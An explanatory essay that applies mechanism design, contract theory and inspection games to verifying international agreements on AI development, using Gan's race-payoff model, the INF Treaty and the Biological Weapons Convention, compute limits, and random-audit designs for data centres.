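# Enforcing AI agreements without observing intent: mechanism design and contract theory

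## What makes an agreement enforceable when intentions are hidden

Two states or two companies are competing to build advanced AI. Both would do better if both held back for a while, since a slower race takes less money and leaves more time to make the systems safe, but neither can tell whether the other would keep a promise to hold back. Two fields of economics deal with agreements of this kind, though economists developed them mostly for auctions, taxes, wages and loans. Mechanism design studies which rules lead to a good result when people know things about themselves that nobody else can check. Contract theory covers how to write an agreement when one side cannot watch what the other does. Applied to AI, both fields address whether an agreement could hold between parties who cannot read each other's intentions.

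Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would open a dialogue on "super intelligence" by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel. The same article reports that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The planned dialogue does not oblige anyone to slow AI development. According to the think tank IFP, however, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (research that AI systems carry out)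 through international coordination.

### The race that follows if nobody monitors

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reduces the problem to a game between two countries. Each decides whether to pause its most advanced AI program or push ahead. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other country's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
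|---|---|---|
| **This country pauses** | C = 2.5 (mutual compliance) | S = 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| **This country advances** | T = 3.2 (its own breakout) | R = 1.0 (an open race) |

A breakout is a secret violation that succeeds before the other side can respond. Gan's payoffs are illustrative rather than estimated and have no unit. They combine a country's chance of surviving, its share of strategic control and its costs. The result depends on their order, which from highest to lowest is breakout, compliance, the race and waiting.

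A government that expects its rival to pause will advance, because advancing yields 3.2 and pausing yields 2.5. It will also advance if it expects the rival to advance, because advancing then yields 1.0 and pausing yields 0.6. Advancing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the government believes the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when both could have had 2.5 by pausing.

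With these payoffs, the two governments would keep racing even if they could see each other's plans, so mistrust is not the cause of the race. A government that knew for certain that its rival was going to pause would also know that it could achieve a breakout.

Intentions matter more if some governments would prefer to keep the agreement. A government might value its own breakout at only 2.0 instead of 3.2, perhaps because it thinks a lone sprint is too dangerous. It would then prefer to pause if its rival pauses (2.5 against 2.0) and to race if its rival races, so it will pause only if it puts the chance of the rival pausing above 44 percent. Two such governments can still end up racing solely because each doubts that the other will pause. They can't settle that doubt by talking, because a government that values breakout at 3.2 has a strong incentive to give the same assurances.

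### Hidden facts, hidden acts and the rules that deal with them

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that sets out what each party reports or does and what happens as a result. An AI agreement would be a mechanism if, for example, each state had to declare its data centres, inspectors visited some of them, and any state that made a false declaration forfeited a deposit. The term comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) recounts that he described a system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance determines the outcome from those messages. Such a system doesn't depend on honesty, because the designer assumes that people will tell the truth only when it serves them.

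*Private information* is something one party knows about itself and the others do not. For example, a developer knows how capable its unreleased model is, while its competitors have to guess. Intentions and the value a government places on breaking out are also private information.

A *hidden action* is something a party does that the others cannot see directly, as when a laboratory trains a new model on machines it has declared for serving customers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the example of a shareholder who can't watch a manager run the company but can see its profits, which depend partly on the manager's work and partly on luck. Profit is a *signal*, a measurable effect of conduct. A data centre's electricity use could be a similar signal for AI. A large training run increases it, but a rush of customers might too.

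Whether a set of rules can work depends on two conditions. The first is *incentive compatibility*, which means that each party does at least as well by reporting honestly or complying as by cheating. A rule requiring states to declare their chips meets this condition if a state does no worse by reporting its whole stock than by hiding some of it. Hurwicz's original version required honesty to be each participant's best choice whatever the others did. Later work often requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each participant expects the others to do.

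The *participation condition* requires that each party's payoff from joining be at least as high as its payoff from staying out. In the example, staying out leads to the race, which has a payoff of 1.0. A state that would get 2.5 from mutual compliance will therefore refuse an agreement whose inspections reduce its payoff by 1.6, because that leaves only 0.9.

Honest reporting gets so much attention, even though real negotiators bluff, because of a theorem called the revelation principle. Suppose that under any set of rules, the parties have settled into playing as well as they can, bluffs included. A designer can then write a second set under which each party reports its private information and the rules convert that report into the bluff the party would have made. No party could gain by changing its bluff under the first set, so none gains by misreporting under the second, and the outcome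 is the same. Therefore, if no scheme based on honest reports can reach a result, no other scheme can either.

The theorem shows only that the rules allow a good outcome, and they may also allow a bad one. Gan's game has this flaw because, even after both countries have signed and paid for monitoring, mutual advancement remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by being the only one to stop. Good rules make compliance a sensible choice for a party that expects others to comply, but they may not create that expectation.

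### Changing what each act pays

An agreement can change the payoff from each action, so it does not have to establish why a party acts. Suppose any country that advances is certain to lose 1.0. Advancing against a pausing rival now yields 2.2 instead of 3.2, which is less than the 2.5 from pausing. Advancing against an advancing rival yields 0, which is less than the 0.6 from pausing. Pausing is now better in both cases, so a country that pauses on principle and one that would cheat if it benefited will both pause.

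Contract theory has the same idea in its simplest model. Write *c(a)* for what an action *a* costs the person who takes it and *t(a)* for the payment that follows. If the other side can observe the action and write a contract on it, it only has to widen the gap between payments until the desired action *a\** satisfies

*t(a\*) − c(a\*) > t(a) − c(a)* for every other action *a*.

Motive does not appear in the formula.

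A secret advance is a hidden action, so a penalty for it is not certain and can follow only if somebody finds out. In Gan's game, the rival imposes the penalty by restarting its own program if it discovers the advance in time. The cheating country then gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. With these payoffs, a chance of discovery of about 32 percent is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

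Some parties will cheat because even the largest enforceable penalty leaves them better off than complying. Suppose a government believes a breakout would bring it lasting supremacy, which it values at 10. If any agreement can take at most 3 from it, cheating still leaves it with 7, far more than compliance offers. In 1975 the economist James Mirrlees showed that, in theory, a very heavy punishment can come close to the ideal outcome in some situations if it is reserved for results that would be highly unlikely under good conduct. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that later work focused on situations where such a threat would be infeasible, and that what the parties own limits what they can pay. Penalties on a state are similarly limited to what others can take from it.

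Intentions still matter, because whoever sets the penalty has to guess the value of T. A penalty that is ample to deter a government with a T of 3.2 won't deter one with a T of 10, and the second government will still sign willingly. Deterrence can also fail without an extreme appetite for power. Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring deters a breakout between two equally capable countries if getting ahead is enough to decide the contest, because the cheating country is ahead at once and the other has no time to respond.

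### Seeing a violation and proving it

Before an act can be penalised, someone has to establish that it took place, and it may not be enough that the injured party saw it. A fact is *verifiable* if a party can prove it to whoever must act on it. If a government could show a joint commission photographs of an undeclared data centre, the violation would be verifiable. If it had only a tip from a spy in the building, the violation would usually be observable but not verifiable, because the government couldn't produce the evidence without losing the spy. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart with first drawing this distinction, in 1986.

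Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, explain that contracts have gaps because the parties may be unable to describe possible future circumstances in enough detail for a court to check afterwards which occurred. The Academy's background paper on contract theory gives an example close to AI, in which a company hires a researcher to develop a new technology. Nobody can specify the invention exactly beforehand, and it may be impossible to prove afterwards how good it was.

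An agreement to avoid "dangerous AI research" would have the same problem, because its drafters cannot list training methods that nobody has invented yet. A promise that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping exchanged in November 2026 is even harder to enforce. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Writing it down would help only partly, because even an officer's own side may not know whether he weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked through it, and the other side is less likely to know.

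Hart and his collaborators partly addressed such gaps by having the contract specify who decides when it cannot specify what should happen. An AI agreement could give a joint commission the right to rule on whether a new training method falls under the limit. Theorists dispute how much of this incompleteness is unavoidable. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* observes that most of the literature does not derive its restricted contracts from anything more fundamental and appeals to transaction costs instead. Those costs seem real between rival states with secrets to protect.

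How much proof a party needs depends on the penalty. A government that responds to a violation by restarting its own program has to convince only itself. If the penalty is money held by a third party, the government has to convince that third party. This problem does not arise in Gan's game, which assumes that any finding is truthful and public. In a real dispute, the accused would deny the violation, and a government with evidence it could not show might seem to have wanted an excuse to race.

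### Three things an AI agreement could ask for

AI chips are processors built for the huge numbers of simple calculations that AI models require. Data centres house thousands of them and supply the electricity and cooling they need. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model, and developers measure its size in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Gan uses "compute" for the chips, data centres and electricity together, and notes that a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. An inspector therefore cannot learn what the chips are being used for just by counting them.

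Counting chips is still useful because training a large model requires them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay there. The inspectors could start immediately if the host country let them in.

A compute limit would require a party to keep its training runs below an agreed number of FLOP, or its stock of chips below an agreed size, and to declare its hardware so that others can check.

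A pause requires more. In Gan's version, both countries stop all research that makes their models more capable for an agreed period, but continue safety research. Gan's test case is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would declare their compute, open their data centres to audits and confine training runs to audited clusters of chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes adding inspectors who work inside the laboratories and question the staff, and argues that unapproved training runs would then be extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for the laboratories they inspect, but less so for any they don't know about.

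Shared testing would leave both sides free to keep building. Each would put new models through agreed tests before release and show the other the results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing tests and safeguards, partly because the next advance in testing may well come from China, which already requires developers to register and test their models. The exchange Bessent described is less demanding because it covers testing methods and doesn't require anyone to share results. Once test results have consequences, a developer has a reason to submit a safer model than the one it plans to release.

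## Writing rules about what can be measured instead of purpose

Under an agreement that forbids training AI models for dangerous ends, an inspector would have to find out why a laboratory started a training run. The laboratory can always give a harmless reason, and the inspector can rarely disprove it. Drafters usually avoid this problem by limiting something physical that the forbidden activity needs. For example, an agreement can limit the compute used in a training run, because the most capable models have needed a lot of it. The inspector would then have to establish only how much compute the run used.

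Such a rule forbids some harmless runs above the threshold, perhaps one for a very large weather-forecasting model, and permits some dangerous runs below it. Drafters may accept these errors because rival governments can agree on how to count arithmetic operations even if they would argue for years over whether a model is dangerous.

### A ban on germs and a ban on missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a rule about purpose. Article I, as published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, forbids states to hold microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. The article gives no figures for quantities, so an inspector who found ten litres of anthrax culture would still have to find out what it was for.

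The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but they have never set up a standing system to verify compliance. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that talks on a verification protocol also failed for political reasons, including disputes over commercial secrets and export controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that a working group was still negotiating over compliance and verification, with five days of talks left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

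The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, took the other approach. Both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* contains a series of counting rules that replace questions about purpose with questions about objects and tests:

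- If a party had flight-tested or deployed one missile of a type to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon.
- The range of a new ballistic missile was the greatest range to which its owner had tested it.
- If a party stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile.
- A launch canister for certain missiles counted as a missile unless its owner proved to the other side that it was empty.

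Each of these rules settled in advance an argument that inspectors would otherwise have had on site. *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001) reports that within three years the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846. Over thirteen years, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. The United States could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the plant in Votkinsk where Soviet workers had assembled SS-20 missiles.

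The treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and the dispute began with a rule that still depended on purpose. A party could test a cruise missile to ranges beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it intended the missile for use elsewhere, such as on ships. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts the accusation that US Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats set out in 2018. He said Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

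Russia denied this and said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but American officials replied that looking at a canister could not show how far the missile flew. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The numerical limit did not prevent the dispute, because each government relied on its own figure for the missile's range. Inspections had also ended in 2001, before the mid-2000s, when Coats said the missile's development began.

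Comparing the two treaties this way is somewhat unfair to the Biological Weapons Convention. The INF Treaty began with two governments and a stock of missiles they could list, whereas the convention has to cover laboratories in 189 countries. The convention's broad wording also has the advantage of covering agents nobody has invented yet. The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, however similar they were to the ones it banned.

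### Telling uses apart without exposing secrets

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace differences of this kind to two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need closer access to detect a violation when military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where states need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to allow.

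Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy, so states have been willing to let inspectors in. INF missiles had the second problem. They were easy to recognise but had many roles in both armies, which Vaynman and Volpe see as the reason the two sides agreed to phase out inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology have both problems. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement they found for technologies in this dead zone, and they consider it flawed because nobody can verify it properly.

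Long-range military missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, and the Soviets rejected the inspections that would have distinguished the two. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

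Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control its military uses to fail. The differences between a military system and a civilian one are likely to lie deep in the code, and a state that let inspectors see that code might reveal the workings of many of its other systems. Vaynman and Volpe's data cover weapons and weapon platforms but not components such as microprocessors, so the data don't directly test a limit on chips. This gap gives supporters of such a limit little encouragement, because Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they left out would also count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. They add that states would have gained little from limiting them anyway.

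War on the Rocks places the computing used for the most advanced models somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A large chip cluster is a physical installation whose parts come from a concentrated supply chain, but intelligence analysts and military programmes may share it with commercial customers.

How easily inspectors can tell banned AI computing from permitted computing depends on how the rule is worded. If an agreement bans only military training runs, inspectors have almost no evidence to go by, since military and civilian developers can use the same chips and similar code. If it bans all training runs above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know which runs are military, much as INF inspectors did not need to know which warhead a missile carried. They still have to tell training from other work on the same chips, which is harder than recognising a missile but probably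 easier than working out what a model is for.

Better wording does little to solve the problem of integration. AI chips serve banks, hospitals and armies, and anyone who studies a cluster closely enough to check a training run will learn other things about it. A state could reduce the problem by doing its large training runs in separate buildings, as the silos separated missiles from space rockets. It would then have to leave expensive chips idle between runs or accept less separation.

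For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess, and watching for the effects. They concede that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for an AI-assisted cyberattack, but a response to a breakout would come too late.

### When a second signal helps

Inspectors who have to tell training from customer service will probably find that every available signal is sometimes wrong. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an additional signal improves a contract. In the basic model an employer, like the shareholder who sees only profits, pays an employee according to a result *x* that luck also affects. The employee dislikes risk, so the employer has to offer more when pay depends heavily on luck. Suppose a second measure *y* is also available. Duke University's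 *Information in moral hazard* (2025) states Holmstrom's result: *y* adds nothing if and only if *x* is a *sufficient statistic* for *x* and *y* given the action *a*. This means that once the employer knows *x*, *y* provides no further information about what the employee did. In symbols, *y* is worthless exactly when the probability of observing the two together splits into

*f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a)*,

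so that the action affects only the part that contains *x* alone. In every other case the contract should use *y* as well.

This is the informativeness principle, which the economist Steven Shavell also published in 1979, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. It covers even signals that the party cannot influence. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies, nearly all of which do well when oil prices rise, regardless of how good their chief executives are. An owner who compares a company with its competitors can remove some of that luck from the executive's bonus. Likewise, an inspector who reads a data centre's electricity meter should check the local temperature, because cooling takes more power in hot weather.

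An example with invented figures shows how much a second signal can contribute. Inspectors check 1,000 data centres that comply with a training limit and 50 that don't. They begin with each operator's declaration of what its chips are doing. The declaration looks suspicious at 90 percent of the violating centres and at 10 percent of the compliant ones, where some lawful job resembles training. The inspectors also measure power draw, which tends to stay high day and night during a long training run but often falls when customers are asleep. Power draw looks suspicious at 80 percent of the violating centres and 10 percent of the compliant ones. Errors in the two signals are unrelated.

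| | Declared chip use alone | Declared chip use and power draw both suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (out of 50) | 45 | 36 |
| Compliant centres wrongly found in violation (out of 1,000) | 100 | 10 |
| Share of findings that are wrong | 69% | 22% |

The false alarm rate (α), the chance that inspectors wrongly find a compliant party in violation, falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The detection probability (p) also falls, from 90 percent to 72 percent, but stays well above the roughly 32 percent needed to remove the gain from cheating in Gan's game. Without the power readings, the inspectors could reduce the wrong findings to 10 only by ignoring nine in ten suspicious declarations at random. They would then catch only 9 percent of the violations.

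The improvement is this large only because the two signals produce errors for different reasons. If a rush of customers distorts both, power draw might look suspicious at 60 of the 100 compliant centres whose declarations already looked suspicious, leaving 60 wrong findings. Inspectors also need their own meter, because if the operator calculates its power figure from its declared chip use, the figure adds no information, which is the exception in Holmstrom's theorem.

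Holmstrom's proof also relies on a simplification called the first-order approach, which checks only whether the employee would gain from working slightly more or slightly less. A government's secret training run would be a much larger deviation. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) derives a condition that accounts for such large deviations. For an AI agreement, the lesson is to choose signals that separate compliance from the violation a party is most likely to attempt. If that violation is building a second, undeclared data centre, a meter that detects a 2 percent overshoot is of little use.

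### Effort moves to whatever nobody measures

An accurate signal can still lead to a bad result if it covers only part of what matters. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee with several tasks. Their central observation, according to VoxEU, was that contracts shift incentives from one task to another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a chief executive who may neglect the company's long-term position if their bonus depends on short-term cash flow.

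Suppose the tasks compete for the same hours, and the employee earns *b* for each hour on the task that the employer can measure and nothing for an hour on the other. Each hour moved to the measured task adds *b* to the employee's pay, so a larger bonus gives a stronger reason to neglect the other. If the employer wants both tasks done, both must be worth the employee's time at the margin. When the employer can't measure one of them, the best contract may therefore pay only a small bonus for the other, or none. This helps explain why many people receive a fixed salary even though some of their work is easy to count.

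A limit on training uses a penalty instead of a bonus, but the effect is similar. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 and gains one unit of capability for each unit it spends on large training runs. It gains only 0.6 for each unit it spends on other routes, such as giving a finished model more computing time per answer, buying better data or finding more efficient algorithms. Without a limit, the developer would spend everything on large runs and gain 100. If the limit holds spending on those runs to 40, the remaining 60 goes to the other routes and yields 36, for a total gain of 76. The limit therefore removes 24 units of capability, though its drafters may have expected it to remove 60.

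That is still a slowdown, but the developer has moved work from large runs, which inspectors have some chance of detecting, to research that inspectors may not see at all. The 0.6 may also rise, since the developer now has a stronger reason to improve the other routes. Shared testing has the same problem if developers tune their models to the agreed tests.

One response is to limit something that all the routes need, such as chips. A cap on the total number of chips would also restrict the computing time a model spends on its answers, but it would harm ordinary customers too. It could also reduce safety research, because a developer that cares more about capability than safety will cut its safety experiments first when computing becomes scarce.

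An exemption for safety research would make the agreement depend on purpose again, because a developer could label almost any experiment as safety work. The INF Treaty had a similar problem with research rockets. Under the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, each side could keep booster rockets that it used only for research and development, but it could have no more than 35 launchers for them, all fixed, above ground and at listed sites. These rules limited what a party could gain by lying about its research. An AI agreement could similarly reserve a fixed amount of computing for safety work at named clusters.

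### Liability without proof of intent

A limit on measured quantities will sometimes catch people who meant no harm. Strict liability in law has the same problem. It requires only that the defendant did the forbidden thing or caused the damage, whereas under fault liability a court must also find that he acted deliberately or carelessly. In many countries, a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if his speedometer is broken. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held an English mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself.

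Strict liability makes violations much easier to prove. A government that exceeds a training limit can't excuse itself by claiming peaceful motives, so its accuser doesn't need a source inside the laboratory to disprove that claim.

Strict liability can also lead to more care. Under a fault rule, a laboratory that follows the accepted precautions owes nothing when an accident happens, so it has little reason to do more or to start fewer large runs. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, including ones that no inspector would have thought to require.

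One objection to ignoring intent is that it is unfair. Suppose a hardware failure forces a laboratory to repeat part of a training run, which puts its total computation 3 percent over the limit. Its government would face the same penalty as one that had planned a violation for months. Many people think that punishment expresses blame and that nobody deserves blame for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented. A practical objection is that a government has less reason to report an honest mistake if it expects no leniency. And if the penalty is that its rival resumes the race, a minor accident could end the agreement.

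Defenders of strict liability usually reply that the parties know the rule in advance and can leave a margin for error. If hardware failures can add up to 5 percent to a run, a laboratory can plan for 95 percent of the limit. This only partly answers the objection, because the laboratory gives up some of what the limit allows, and some accidents will exceed any margin it could reasonably keep.

A better reply is to ignore intent when deciding whether a party broke the rules, but consider it when setting the penalty. International anti-doping rules work roughly this way. An athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has broken the rules whatever the explanation, but the length of the ban depends on fault, and an athlete who proves he was not at fault can avoid a ban. Under an AI agreement, any run over the limit could count as a violation and lead to extra inspections, but the party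 could reduce any further penalty by proving that it exceeded the limit by accident. The burden of proof would then fall on the party that holds the records, as it fell on the owner of a launch canister under the INF Treaty.

However, a government that plans a violation can also prepare evidence of an accident. In Gan's game, a breakout is worth 0.7 more than compliance (3.2 against 2.5), so even the reduced penalty for a violation on that scale would have to exceed 0.7 to deter it, and be higher still if inspectors might miss the violation. A 3 percent overshoot is unlikely to be worth nearly as much as a breakout. The agreement could therefore tie the penalty to the measured size of the excess, so that a small overshoot brings a small penalty and nobody needs to decide in minor cases whether the laboratory intended it.

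## Declarations and random inspections

Once an agreement limits something inspectors can measure, each party has to tell the others how much it has and where. Suppose a state declares 100 data centres and lists how many chips each one holds and what the chips are doing. Inspectors pick some of the centres at random, visit them and compare what they find with the list. If the two don't match, the other side responds. In Gan's game, it does so by restarting its own AI program.

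A declaration makes a violation easier to prove, because inspectors only have to show that the state's statement is false. For example, a centre with 20,000 chips may otherwise be lawful, but it is a violation if the state declared only 12,000.

Visiting all 100 centres would be expensive and would expose far more secrets than visiting ten. Fewer visits can be enough, because cheating stops being worth the risk well before it is certain to fail.

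### How likely detection has to be

The detection probability (*p*) is the chance that inspectors find a violation in time for the other side to answer it. Suppose the rival complies. A country that also complies gets C. A country that cheats gets R if inspectors find out, because the race then resumes, and T if they don't. Complying pays at least as much as cheating if

*C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T*,

which rearranges to

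*p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)*.

The numerator is how much a successful breakout adds to the payoff from compliance. The denominator is the difference in payoff between a successful breakout and one that inspectors expose. With Gan's payoffs the fraction is 0.7/2.2, which gives the figure of about 32 percent. Even if inspectors missed two violations out of three, cheating would be worse on average than complying, because exposure leaves a country 1.5 worse off than compliance, while success leaves it only 0.7 better off.

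The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. It rises to 63 percent for a government that values a breakout at 5 and to 83 percent for one that values it at 10. It also rises if the agreement is worth less to those who keep it. If mutual compliance yielded 2.0 instead of 2.5, inspectors would need a detection probability of 55 percent.

A country may still cheat when inspections reach the threshold. Its government may value a breakout more than its rivals suppose, or think the inspectors are incompetent. At a detection probability of 32 percent, cheating succeeds 68 percent of the time. A compliant rival facing a cheater can then expect a payoff of about 0.73 (0.6 if the breakout succeeds and 1.0 if it doesn't), which is worse than the 1.0 from an open race. A government that worries about this will want more inspections than deterrence alone requires.

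### Which declarations to check

Economists studied the same problem in loans and insurance, under the name *costly state verification*. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models two people, such as an entrepreneur with an uncertain income and an investor who can learn that income only through a costly audit. They agree in advance when an audit will take place and how much the entrepreneur will pay in each case.

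Without an audit, the payment can't depend on what the project earned, because the entrepreneur would always claim the result with the smallest payment. He therefore pays a fixed sum when the project does well, and is audited only when he says he can't pay it. This is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. Insurance with a deductible works the same way, since nobody checks losses that are too small to claim.

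The investor audits the reports that a liar would want to make. An entrepreneur gains nothing by claiming a success he didn't have, so the investor can accept such a claim without checking it. Under a cap on chips, a state would gain by declaring fewer chips than it had, and under a limit on training, it would gain by declaring that a training centre was serving customers. Inspectors should spend most of their visits checking declarations that would benefit the state if they were false.

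In this contract the investor audits every claim of failure, but Townsend goes on to show that random audits can be better for both people. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the entrepreneur owes 60 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. An entrepreneur who has earned 100 keeps 40 if he is honest. If he claims to have earned 40, he keeps 80, unless an audit exposes the lie and he loses everything. When the investor audits a fraction *π* of the bad reports, honesty pays at least as much as lying if

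*40 ≥ (1 − π) · 80*,

so auditing half of them is enough. The investor gets the same honest reports at half the cost. If the entrepreneur dislikes risk, an even lower rate will do.

Random audits that depend on the report remain the best policy in much more general settings. Rewarding people whose reports an audit confirms can also help, because the reward increases the difference between what honest people and liars can expect from an audit.

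Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to distribute among many parties. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, analyse an authority that divides a resource among several claimants, who all want as much as possible, and can audit only some of them. The best rule combines targeted random audits with changes to what the claimants receive. An AI agreement might face this problem if laboratories applied for shares of a computing reserve for safety research. The authority could audit a random selection of the largest requests and limit how much extra computing a large request brings, to make exaggerating less attractive.

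The right audit rate can also depend on how long a party has been making the same report. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* considers taxpayers who start with a low income and may at some point move permanently to a high one. The tax office does not audit people who report a low income at first, and begins random audits only once the low reports have continued past a threshold, because a recent change in income is unlikely early on and grows more likely with time. This delay suits tax offices, which can collect unpaid tax later. But a state that knew it had six months without inspections could use that time for a breakout, so an AI agreement should keep some chance of an inspection at all times.

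### Why inspectors should commit to a rate

We have assumed so far that inspectors always carry out the checks they promised. But inspections cost money, and inspectors may be tempted to save it by skipping some. The mathematical study of this problem came out of Cold War research on disarmament.

In an early report, the American scholar Seymour Melman judged that the security gained by relaxing the arms race was well worth the risk that somebody would evade inspection. Dresher (1962), working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then modelled inspection as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. He assumed that the inspector could examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an arms factory's assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

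*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how research on arms control inspections developed. Until about 1968, researchers concentrated on a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led them to study material accountancy, in which inspectors check whether a plant can account for all its nuclear material. From 1985 they worked on agreements with far-reaching inspections, including the INF Treaty. *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980) compared ways to sample when verifying the MX, an American nuclear missile.

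In the basic inspection game, each side has only two choices. The table adapts this game to Gan's payoffs. One country has already decided to comply and may check the other. Checking subtracts 0.1 from the inspecting country's payoff and always exposes a violation in time. The first number in each cell is the inspecting country's payoff and the second is the inspected country's.

| | The inspected country complies | The inspected country cheats |
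|---|---|---|
| **The inspecting country checks** | 2.4, 2.5 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| **The inspecting country doesn't check** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If the inspected country always complies, the other country loses 0.1 by checking, so it stops. Without checks, the inspected country gets 3.2 from cheating. If it cheats, checking is worthwhile again, and once checks resume, the inspected country prefers to comply.

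The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that both countries choose at random. The inspecting country checks with probability 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the inspected country. The inspected country cheats with probability 25 percent. A check that exposes cheating raises the inspecting country's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, before subtracting the check's cost of 0.1, so the expected benefit of a check (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1) equals its cost.

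Each country's probability depends on the other country's payoffs. If the penalty were harsher, so that a country caught cheating got a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the inspecting country would check only 22 percent of the time. The other would still cheat 25 percent of the time, because the inspecting country's payoffs wouldn't have changed.

The inspecting country does better if it can announce an inspection rate and stick to it. Suppose it commits to checking 33 percent of the time. Cheating then yields an average of 2.47, slightly less than the 2.5 from complying, so the other country always complies. The inspecting country's payoff rises from 2.03 in the mixed equilibrium to 2.47, while the inspected country still gets 2.5.

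An inspector can announce in advance how often he will inspect, but a party that has promised to comply can't openly threaten to break its word. Maschler (1966) based his solution on this difference in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call the inspector's advantage *leadership*. Various international safeguards systems already use it, according to Avenhaus and Okada (1992) in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. Their paper extends the analysis to inspections that can raise false alarms, which make deterrence harder because a compliant party may suffer too.

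An announced inspection rate is hard to maintain because inspections find no violations when everyone complies, and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying for them. If inspectors quietly cut back and the other side notices, cheating becomes attractive again. The inspecting party therefore has to give up some of its freedom to skip inspections.

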